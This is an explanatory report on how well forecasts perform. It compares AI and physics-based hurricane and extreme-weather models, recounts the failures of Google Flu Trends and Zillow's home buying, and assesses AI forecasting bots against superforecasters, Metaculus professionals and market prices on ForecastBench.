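The weighted average more than doubled the error in the first season and was the best combination in the third. The six-week median was the best in 2023–24 and the worst a year later. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows suit changeable seasons and long ones suit stable seasons, but a forecaster would have to know in advance which kind was coming. In every season some weighted version beat the unweighted median, but it was a different version each time. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may still be the best choice for now.

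### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are harder to evaluate than epidemic forecasts, because there are far fewer outcomes and some take years to arrive. The best systematic comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 169 people between June and October 2022 about long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They included experts in these subjects and superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments.

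By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had been resolved. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so a general tendency to underestimate new technology can't explain their errors on AI.

The pattern seems to have continued. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Alexander (2026) writes that top human forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, and that AI forecasting systems have too. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. That November, a proof produced with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

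Alexander reports that some experts see no problem, since even good forecasters will sometimes be surprised. They are right about the 5% forecast, because a calibrated forecaster who gives 5% to twenty different events should expect one of them to happen. The forecast's Brier score was a terrible 0.90, but one bad score isn't enough to tell a biased forecaster from an unlucky one.

A long list of surprises isn't conclusive either if whoever compiled it was looking for surprises. The count must also include forecasts that were right or that predicted progress too early. Suppose forecasters gave 5% to each of twenty unrelated AI milestones and four or more happened. If the forecasts were accurate, that would occur in only about one in 63 such sets, so luck would be a poor explanation. But AI milestones are seldom unrelated. A single model that is much better than expected can reach several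 in the same month, just as one new variant can make the forecasts for fifty states wrong.

Bad luck should make forecasts too fast about as often as too slow, so it doesn't easily explain errors in one direction. The 2022 tournament is the better evidence, because its organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers and then scored the ones that resolved. Alexander's "every year" claim is broader but has a less systematic basis. Together, they suggest that a real lag is more likely than bad luck, though 38 questions on several subjects can't show how large the lag is.

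If the lag is real, a single jump in AI ability would not explain it, because forecasters would have caught up within a year or so. Repeated errors in the same direction are better explained by progress that keeps accelerating while forecasters extrapolate from the slower past. They could correct for this by predicting faster progress. That would work while the acceleration lasted, but once it stopped they would predict too much progress, much as epidemic forecasters kept predicting growth at the peak.

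A forecaster's record on other questions is also a poor guide to how well it will predict AI progress. Alexander notes that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about world events, but they too have expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. He also thinks that people working on AI safety would be the easiest to persuade to use automated forecasts, for instance when deciding on policy or grants, though they would be relying on these systems for forecasts about AI, where the systems' record looks worst.

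## Forecasting systems in service: weather, influenza searches and house prices

Weather services publish forecasts several times a day, even when the weather is hard to predict, and soon learn whether they were right. They therefore have the best record of how machine-learning forecasts perform once people depend on them, and the leading AI models have done very well. Google's estimates of influenza from web searches and the house-price forecasts that Zillow used to buy homes both failed in service.

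### Hurricane tracks

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center predicts each tropical cyclone's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. After the season it measures how far each predicted position was from the actual one. It compares these errors with those of a formula that uses only the storm's recent motion and the typical behavior of past storms.

In 2025 the center used AI models in live forecasting for the first time. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compare its official forecasts with those of Google DeepMind's model for the same storms and times. The errors are in nautical miles:

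| Region and lead time | Baseline | Official forecast | DeepMind | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 88.8 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 293.5 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 428.8 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 71.6 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 157 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 230.9 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 403.7 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

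Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly" outperformed the center in the Atlantic up to three days ahead. At three days, DeepMind's error was 18% smaller than the center's, though "slightly" seems fair on skill scores, since DeepMind removed 77% of the baseline's error and the center removed 72%. Skill scores are close when two forecasters both remove most of a weak baseline's error, even if one is clearly better.

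The five-day results are less certain. The center issues a new forecast every six hours, so 59 forecasts come from a handful of storms, and a 3% difference could easily be luck. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones, because DeepMind's forecasts were not yet available.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), a summary of the company's August paper in *Nature*, reports an improvement of about a day, meaning that DeepMind's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That figure comes from a backtest on storms of 2023 and 2024, but live results were similar. In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's average three-day error was 66.5 nautical miles, and the two-day error of the leading European physics-based model was 65.2. The center's official forecasts were already better than that model's, so DeepMind's advantage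 over them at three days was only about nine hours.

DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that through 6 September its track errors were up to 30% smaller than the center's at five days, while its wind-speed forecasts were about as good. That figure combines the Atlantic and the Pacific, and according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), El Niño brought a record number of Pacific storms and a quiet Atlantic season. In 2025 DeepMind's five-day error was 22% smaller than the center's in the eastern Pacific but slightly larger in the Atlantic, so the 2026 figure may depend heavily on where the storms were.

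Hurricane Isaias hit Destin, Florida, on 9 October 2026. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that three days before landfall, DeepMind predicted its timing to within a few hours. The main European and American physics-based ensembles, which run a model many times from slightly different starting points, put landfall too far west and at least a day too late.

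The people who keep these scores are not fully independent of Google. James Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures, is a co-author of the *Nature* paper, as are Cangialosi, Martinez and the founder of the company that analysed Isaias. As with Google's epidemic forecasts, this connection matters less in a live test, and outsiders can recompute the errors.

### What the human forecasters add

The center's forecasters see DeepMind's output before they issue their own forecast, so the official track already reflects some of the model's skill. They also deliberately give up some accuracy for consistency. Evacuations are expensive, and a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours is hard to act on, so forecasters move the official track gradually until they are sure a change is real. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track jumped around while the official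 one moved steadily east. DeepMind had the smaller average error, but Franklin thought the center had settled on the right track sooner.

Human forecasters have also been better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. They caught more of these episodes over 2023–25, though most of that period was before the center started using AI.

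The center's warnings include a cone around the predicted track. To build it, the center draws a circle at each lead time large enough to contain two-thirds of its errors over the previous five years. For 2026, the Atlantic circle at five days has a radius of 200 nautical miles. Williams and Goodman used the same idea for their telephone-line intervals, and it works here because the center has kept a record of every forecast.

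Not every AI model has matched DeepMind's success. Lowry writes that the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but was worse than a simple climatological formula at predicting wind speed. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* attributes the wind-speed errors to a grid too coarse to resolve a storm's core and a training method that smooths out the strongest winds. The grid can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's model uses data at about the same resolution, 28 kilometers. But DeepMind also trained its model directly on records of nearly 5,000 storms. ECMWF has since trained a second model to correct the first one's errors, which cut the wind-speed error to a third in a backtest on 2025 but has not yet been shown to work in a live season.

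### Why weather suits machine learning

Weather offers far more data than most forecasting problems. DeepMind trained its model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data as well as the storm records. The laws of physics also stay the same, so a pattern learned from 1985 still holds in 2026, even though the warming climate makes some kinds of weather more common. One model can also learn from data for the whole planet, which is a large-scale form of cross-learning.

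Developers get quick and frequent feedback. The center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, each for up to eight future times, and could check each one within five days. Developers also can't easily make a model look good by comparing it with a weak rival, because physics-based models have improved for decades and their scores are public.

The yearly baseline also shows when a season was hard to forecast, as it did for influenza in 2024–25. In 2025, the center's five-day errors for Atlantic wind speed were 50% above their average for the previous five years, but the baseline's errors were 90% above theirs, so the center's skill score rose from 32% to 46%.

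AI weather models still depend heavily on physics-based ones. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, note that most AI models start from a physics-based system's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The AI models' record therefore supports adding machine learning to an existing forecasting system, but it is little evidence of how they would perform without one.

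### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A model trained on past weather might fail in conditions it has not seen before. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on temperatures and winds that broke local records set between 1979 and 2017. They compared three AI models with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins.

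Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that even a perfect model of this type would show the same pattern. The three AI models each gave a single number, and their developers trained them to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees, and the record is 41. The average is 39, so if the record is broken, the forecast is 3 degrees too low. Forecasting 42 every day would be exactly right on record-breaking days, but its average squared error over all days would be 14, compared with 5 for forecasting 39.

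In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), Biegert, Zhang and colleagues later tested how much the scoring matters. The physics-based model tended to win when they scored only the records that occurred, while AI models generally won on measures that also counted false alarms. The AI models lost points mostly for failing to predict records, and the physics-based model mostly for predicting records that didn't occur. Neither approach is neutral, since one of the measures penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

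Most of the differences came from poor calibration. The models differed less in how well they told likely records from unlikely ones, which suggests that recalibration could fix much of the problem. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated every model in the same way and found the AI forecasts more informative about extremes in most settings.

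Newer AI models produce an ensemble of possible outcomes, so they can give a record some probability even when the average stays below it. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them on heat over land in 2022:

| System | Records hotter than every member of the ensemble | Records observed ÷ records forecast | Brier score improvement over ECMWF's ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
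| The same, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherNext 2 (Google) | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |
| GenCast (Google) | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |

The first column covers a range of lead times, and the other two cover forecasts made three days ahead. The physics-based ensemble missed about four records in ten entirely. A standard statistical correction fixed that, but only by forecasting about 40% more records than occurred. The AI ensembles missed few records and forecast about the right number.

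Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year and included cold and wind. All four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold at the record threshold when measured against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Their error on heat records was 18% to 34% lower at two days ahead and 2% to 10% lower at ten days. For wind, one AI ensemble was better than the physics-based ensemble throughout, one was worse throughout, and the other two lost their advantage on the most extreme winds at longer lead times.

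Some of these gains depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. When the researchers used ECMWF's own analyses instead of ERA5, three of the four AI models generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble on heat at the record threshold, though they mostly did better on heat that exceeded the record by larger margins. ECMWF's model may fit ECMWF's analyses better, just as models trained on ERA5 may fit ERA5 better. Weather station readings avoid this problem, and Wessel and colleagues report that these readings confirmed their results.

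A model can also score well on extremes mainly because of its forecasts for ordinary days. Van Velthoven and colleagues found only 28 cases of heat that beat the old record by more than twice the usual year-to-year variation. WeatherNext 2's overall score for predicting such heat was 61% better than the physics-based ensemble's, but its score was 18% worse in the 28 cases where it occurred. The overall score was better because the model raised fewer false alarms. That is useful, since people stop heeding warnings that keep turning out wrong.

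The newer models have caught up on heat and cold, and are probably now ahead, but their results for wind are still mixed. Both tests cover only 2022 and took place after the outcomes were known. A few years of live forecasts would be better evidence than another test on the same year.

### Three and four weeks ahead

AI's advantage shrinks at longer range. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) explains that forecasts two to six weeks ahead are notoriously difficult because current conditions are of limited help in making them. The baseline is climatology, or how often each kind of weather usually occurs at that time of year.

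ECMWF launched the AI Weather Quest, a live contest, in August 2025. Every week, teams forecast temperature, pressure and rainfall around the world for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. For each forecast, they give probabilities for five bands of outcomes that are equally likely in the historical record. A forecast based only on climatology therefore always assigns 20% to each band.

ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* names seven teams that beat climatology between December and February, out of roughly forty that took part. As in M5, most entrants would have done better by submitting the baseline. The winning team, from Microsoft and several universities, used machine learning to correct errors in ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. According to the team's own account, MicroEnsemble's *AI Weather Quest*, its forecasts had twice the skill of ECMWF's standard corrected forecasts, though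 skill at this range is small.

Many of the other strong entries also combined machine learning with physics-based forecasts. ECMWF reported in its newsletters that AI improved on physics-based models most clearly for rainfall, and that more teams beat climatology as the contest went on.

### Google Flu Trends

From 2008 to 2015, Google published estimates of current influenza levels based on people's searches. The CDC's figures on doctor visits for influenza-like illness arrived a week or two late, and Google hoped to fill the gap. Its engineers looked through 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 past CDC figures. With so many candidates, some terms will match by coincidence. Searches about high-school basketball, for example, fitted well because the basketball season also falls in winter, and the engineers removed them by hand.

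Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, reported that their model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC figures that they had not used to build it. But correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together. Estimates that were always twice the true figures would still have a correlation of 1.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google's estimates exceeded the CDC's figures in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and were at one point more than double them in the winter of 2012–13. A simple projection from the CDC's delayed figures and the time of year had an average error 36% smaller than Google's. Adding Google's estimates to this projection cut its error by 25%, so the searches did contain useful information. Google would have had a better product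 if it had used them to improve such a projection.

Google's engineers blamed the error on heavy news coverage, which may have led healthy people to search for influenza. Lazer and colleagues pointed to changes in the search engine, such as suggested searches and possible diagnoses for symptoms. Under either explanation, the relationship between searches and illness had changed since the model learned it. The CDC's figures showed the error within weeks, but Google revised its formula only occasionally.

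### Zillow's home-buying programme

The property website Zillow began buying homes in 2018. It made owners a quick offer, did light repairs and tried to resell within months. To make money, it had to predict what a home would sell for three to six months later.

In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying programme and lay off about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million in the third quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on homes in the fourth. The home-buying division lost $881 million before tax that year. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

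In its letter to shareholders, Zillow said its forecasts had been wrong in both directions, by much more than it had modeled as possible. The average result per home went from a gain of nearly 6% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Zillow blamed the pandemic, which had briefly frozen the housing market and then driven prices up at an unprecedented rate. By this account, the company's main mistake was to trust forecast ranges that were too narrow, the same fault Gardner found in the M1 data.

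The programme had another weakness that more accurate ranges would not have fixed. Suppose Zillow's estimates are right on average, but half are 7% too high and half are 7% too low. For a home worth $500,000, it offers either $535,000 or $465,000. Owners with a good idea of their home's value accept the high offers and refuse the low ones, so Zillow overpays by $35,000 for every home it buys. A test on all homes would find no bias, because the bias appears only among homes whose owners accept. The 7% is realistic. In 2021, Zillow's published estimates of current value had a median error of about 7% for homes that were not on the market, and about 2% for homes with an asking price, which the estimate could use.

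### Comparing the cases

| | Hurricane forecasts | Google Flu Trends | Zillow's home buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the outcome | Up to five days | One or two weeks | Several months |
| Stability | Constant physical laws | Changing search engine and habits | Pandemic housing market |
| Baseline | Scored every year | Available, but beat Google's estimates | None published for resale forecasts |
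| Public record | Forecasts and errors | Weekly estimates | Mainly financial results |

Fast feedback isn't enough, since Google had it and still published flu estimates that were too high for most of two years. Someone also has to compare the forecasts with a baseline and change the system when the baseline is more accurate. These three cases can't show which of the four conditions matters most, because weather forecasting meets all of them.

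Organizations chose to use these systems rather than being assigned them at random. Weather agencies adopt AI models that have already done well in tests, and they have experts to catch mistakes. Zillow chose to expand quickly in an unusual market. If it had kept buying homes, it might have recovered or lost far more. Its rival Opendoor kept buying homes and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when the housing market turned. That suggests the business was risky for any forecaster, but it doesn't show how much of either company's loss came from bad forecasts.

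Well-known failures are also a poor guide to how often deployed systems fail. Outsiders could check Google's estimates because the CDC publishes its own figures, and Zillow had to report its losses because its shares trade publicly. A private firm that drops a bad forecasting model seldom announces it. Systems that work for years also attract little attention, so it is unclear whether the well-known cases make failure seem more or less common than it is.

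## Live question tournaments: AI systems against people and market prices

Weather models can learn from decades of hourly measurements, but there is no comparable record for predicting whether a government will call an early election or a company will go public. Until recently, people made these forecasts. Language models can now read the news and give a probability, and since 2024 researchers have scored them on live questions alongside skilled human forecasters. By late 2026 the best systems were well ahead of the public and very close to the best human forecasters. There is much less evidence that they can improve on market prices, which anyone can look up.

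### How a forecasting scaffold works

A language model by itself can draw only on its training data, which may be months out of date. Developers therefore put it inside a scaffold, software that searches for news, asks the model for several forecasts and combines them. The forecasting website Metaculus runs 65 simple bots of its own, mainly to compare the models inside them. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus describes roughly these steps:

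1. The program searches the internet and collects a summary of recent news.
2. It gives the model the question, the exact rules for deciding the outcome, the news summary and the date.
3. It asks the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way the answer could turn out to be no and one way it could be yes.
4. It reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly, and asks for a probability.
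5. It does this five times and submits a combined figure.

The reminder in step 4 suits these questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, the answer to 67% of the yes-or-no questions was no.

Other developers build much more elaborate scaffolds. The developer of GreeneiBot2, which won that tournament, says the bot runs several research processes in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes a system from Cassi AI that splits each question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

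These systems are cheap compared with people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the American rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring but doesn't show that any of the forecasts is right, since all three could have relied on the same public information.

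It is hard to tell how much of a bot's performance comes from its scaffold and how much from the model inside it. One of Metaculus's simple bots finished first in the first quarter of 2025 and another finished second in the next quarter, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th out of 173. Newer models, and not only more elaborate scaffolds, may explain that drop, because Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged all season while other developers could switch to newer models. The best simple bot used GPT-5.1, and nine of the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4. Alexander put general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems in November 2026.

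Letting a model reason for longer seems to help. Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and a version that reasoned more, and the version that reasoned more did better all eight times. If the extra reasoning made no difference and the eight comparisons were independent, that would happen about once in 256 tries. The comparisons weren't fully independent, though, because they used the same questions.

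### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus also pays for a comparison between the bots and people. It picks ten "Pros" with excellent records on its site and asks them some of the same questions. In spring 2026 the two groups shared 99 scored questions, on subjects including politics, health and sport. Typical questions in the tournament were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May.

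The Pros had three days for each question and could read and comment on one another's forecasts. The bots couldn't see any of this. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their scores on the other 198 questions, so no bot got onto the team by being lucky on the questions that counted. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared them by the probability each team had given to what actually happened:

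bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

Suppose the Pros give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 70%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.70/0.80), or about −13. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.30/0.20), or about +41, because they gave that outcome a higher probability than the Pros did. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score per question | 95% range |
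|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

In Q2 2025 the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was 0.3%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which means two equally good teams would end up at least that far apart 93.5% of the time. The summer range in the table, derived from that p-value, is wide enough to allow a real lead of several points for either side.

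The change from 2025 to 2026 is much too large to be luck, but its timing is odd. The bots seemed to fall further behind over the first four seasons, although the ranges overlap so much that the true gap may have been about 15 points throughout. Nearly all of the gap then disappeared between one comparison and the next. The further narrowing from spring to summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

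The average gap also doesn't show which side usually does better. In spring the Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but the bots nearly matched their average because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If each team had an even chance on every question, the Pros would win that many only about once in 200 seasons. So the Pros probably still had an edge on a typical question, even though the average gap wasn't statistically significant. The average depends heavily on a few large misses. If the Pros give an outcome 20%, the bots give it 1% and it happens, the bots lose 300 points. Over 99 questions, that lowers their average by 3 points, which is more than the whole gap in either 2026 season.

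The website slightly favors the bots by rejecting numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the range the question allows. This protects error-prone bots from their worst scores, whereas people can't enter such forecasts in the first place. The spring team beat the Pros by 3.47 points on numerical questions and lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions, but both samples are small.

Individual bots are further behind the Pros than the bot team is. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. In summer only four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Averaging helped the bots, but including too many of them made the average worse. A team of all 274 summer bots would have scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for a team of the ten best. Most of the 274 were evidently too inaccurate to improve the average.

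### The Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, mainly for people. Developers may enter bots, but the bots can't win prizes. In the spring 2026 Cup, humans came first and second, and Preseen's bot came third. That July, Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. By 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points to the best human's 621, and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

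De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks they are close, but he describes the Cups as more like exhibition matches than strict tests. With about fifty questions, luck matters a great deal. When Astral Codex Ten compared the final spring ranking with the summer ranking in July, only two humans and two bots were in the top ten of both, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. The next Cup started in August and runs until 1 January 2027.

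Forecasters disagree about whether bots will far surpass the best people. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that much of the error comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and that people are already near the limit. Astral Codex Ten generally disagrees with their view of AI but had found no decisive refutation of this argument. It expects an answer within a year or two, because bots would be well ahead of people by mid-2027 if the current trend continues.

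De Neufville gives a reason to expect further gains. Some of the bots' failures are mundane, such as being unable to read certain web pages, and developers can probably fix them. The bots also do research that few people would have time for. For one Cup question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The two 2026 comparisons with the Pros can't show whether the bots have reached a ceiling or are on their way past the Pros, because the gap would be close to zero in either case.

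### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is much larger, with 500 yes-or-no questions in each round. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. The rest are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Entrants may use any scaffold.

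The institute reports results on a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Someone who always says 50% has an index of 50, and a perfect forecaster has 100. As Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, a forecaster would score 68.9, for example, by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

That was the superforecasters' score when Harford wrote. The best AI system had 68.8, ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61. When these are converted back to Brier scores, the superforecasters and the best AI system both had about 30% less squared error than the public, and the untuned models had slightly more. So the claim that AI forecasts better than ordinary people is well supported for specialised systems, but not for chatbots in general.

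In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Unlike earlier parity claims from backtests, this one used AI forecasts of events that had not yet happened. Cassi AI's system came closest, with a p-value of 0.41 for the hypothesis that it and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. None of these values is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but there may have been too little data to detect a difference, since the superforecasters had answered only 57 of the market questions that had resolved by August.

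AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Cassi's system was the first publicly named entry to rank above them on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often need judgment about one-off events.

The institute cautioned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so people and machines answered different questions, and the statistical adjustment used to compare them becomes less reliable with time. It also said that more results could change the ranking, and that the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the data fit a tie better than an AI lead. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote in October that more human forecasts were on the way.

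### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* eight days after the announcement. It sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its arguments are still worth checking individually, and the institute concedes some of them.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* mainly criticizes the benchmark for comparing two-year-old human forecasts with machines that improve every month. The people also worked largely alone and under time pressure, although earlier research found that superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment says about eight superforecasters answered each question, whereas it assigns at least 16 to a client's basic order, and they can also revise their forecasts as news arrives.

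The Metaculus comparison answers much of this objection. Its Pros answered the same questions as the bots in the same week and could discuss them, and the bots still came within two points in both 2026 seasons. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus to support its position, because the Pros had led "by a large margin" in every comparison. That was true of the four seasons published by then, but it no longer holds after the 2026 results. Good Judgment's own teams might be better than the Metaculus Pros. The company proposes a new public contest in which people and AI systems would keep updating their forecasts on questions nominated by decision-makers.

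Good Judgment also objects that the dataset questions suit machines and that developers now know exactly where they come from. Some market questions are similar, such as one that asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment's clients, however, ask about new risks and crises on which data are thin. This is a fair criticism of both tournaments. Questions also have to resolve fairly soon to be useful for scoring, so neither tournament has produced much evidence yet about forecasts several years ahead.

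Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who worries that if developers keep entering new systems, one will eventually pass the superforecasters by chance. ForecastBench had hundreds of entries by August, so the top one has probably benefited from some luck. Metaculus avoids this problem by picking its team on separate questions.

ForecastBench shows entrants a recent price for each market question, and some models copy it. The institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. A model that does this will look skilled because markets are fairly accurate.

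### What copying the price would score

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) worked out how skilled it would look, using ForecastBench's published scoring code and 423,396 published forecasts on market questions that had resolved by August.

On a market question, ForecastBench subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due from the entrant's squared error. Matching that price therefore gives an adjusted score of zero. To turn the adjusted score into an index, the program first adds back the average squared error of the market, which was 0.0769 in August. But the price shown to entrants is ten days older, and its average squared error is 0.0076 higher. An entrant who simply submitted it would thus end up with a Brier score of about 0.0845, and

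100 × (1 − √0.0845) = 70.93

| Market questions, August 2026 | Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 0.235 | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 0.102 | 68.1 |
| The price shown, unchanged | 0.085 | 70.93 |
| The price on the due date | 0.077 | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 0.060 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 0.055 | 76.6 |

The top two rows come from ForecastBench's own test, which gave models the same questions with and without the market price. The models barely beat a constant forecast of 50% without the price and did far better with it, but on average their changes to the price made it less accurate. These models lack the tools that scaffolded entries have, so the 51.5 is weak evidence of how Cassi's system would do without a price.

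Dominus then tested each of 527 entries against the market. With so many tests, a few entries will seem to beat the price by luck, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After that correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

The figure of 442 somewhat understates how well these entries did. Dominus describes them as losing to the price they were shown, but the test uses the adjusted score, which compares them with the newer price on the due date. An entry that copied the older price would lose slightly on average, and over thousands of questions that loss could count as significant. Entries do slightly better in a direct comparison with the older price, where 204 of the 273 on the leaderboard (75%) scored 70.93 or less.

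Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, because the institute had included them as a human benchmark from the start. It is much less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was top of the table, so its luck up to July is part of why anyone tested it in August.

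On their 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market had 0.100, a skill score of 0.17 with the price as the baseline. The superforecasters had also seen a price; one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." People can evidently improve on a price they have seen, though 57 questions is a small sample and the uncertainty range nearly includes zero.

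The published index can also change when the forecasts don't. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because newer questions were harder for the market, which raised the amount the program adds back to everyone's error. In April, Good Judgment said the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', but with August's amount added back, the same difference would be about 33%. The difference in adjusted scores is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on that amount.

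### Worse than the price, but still useful

A forecast can lose to the price and still contain information that the price lacks. When someone averages two probabilities, the Brier score of the result is

average of the two Brier scores − (mean squared difference between the forecasts) ÷ 4

Suppose the market has a Brier score of 0.080 and an AI system has 0.090. If their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the average of the two forecasts scores 0.085 − 0.04/4 = 0.075, which is better than the market alone. If they typically differ by only 5 points, the average scores about 0.084, and the user would do better to use the market price alone. Averaging improves on the market only when the typical difference is more than about 14 points.

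Copying the market price is therefore a poor strategy for forecasts meant to supplement a market, even though it produces a respectable score. The count of 442 losing entries doesn't show how many of them would improve the price if averaged with it, but someone could check using ForecastBench's data. For a question with no market, a system that matches good human forecasters may be the best source available.

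### Federal Reserve decisions

Interest-rate decisions are a hard test of what AI adds, because traders already stake large sums on them. Angelo (2026), in *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions*, reports on a study in which the prediction market Kalshi beat professional forecasters. If the outcome a market favors always happens, a rival can improve on the market only by giving that outcome a higher probability than the price implies.

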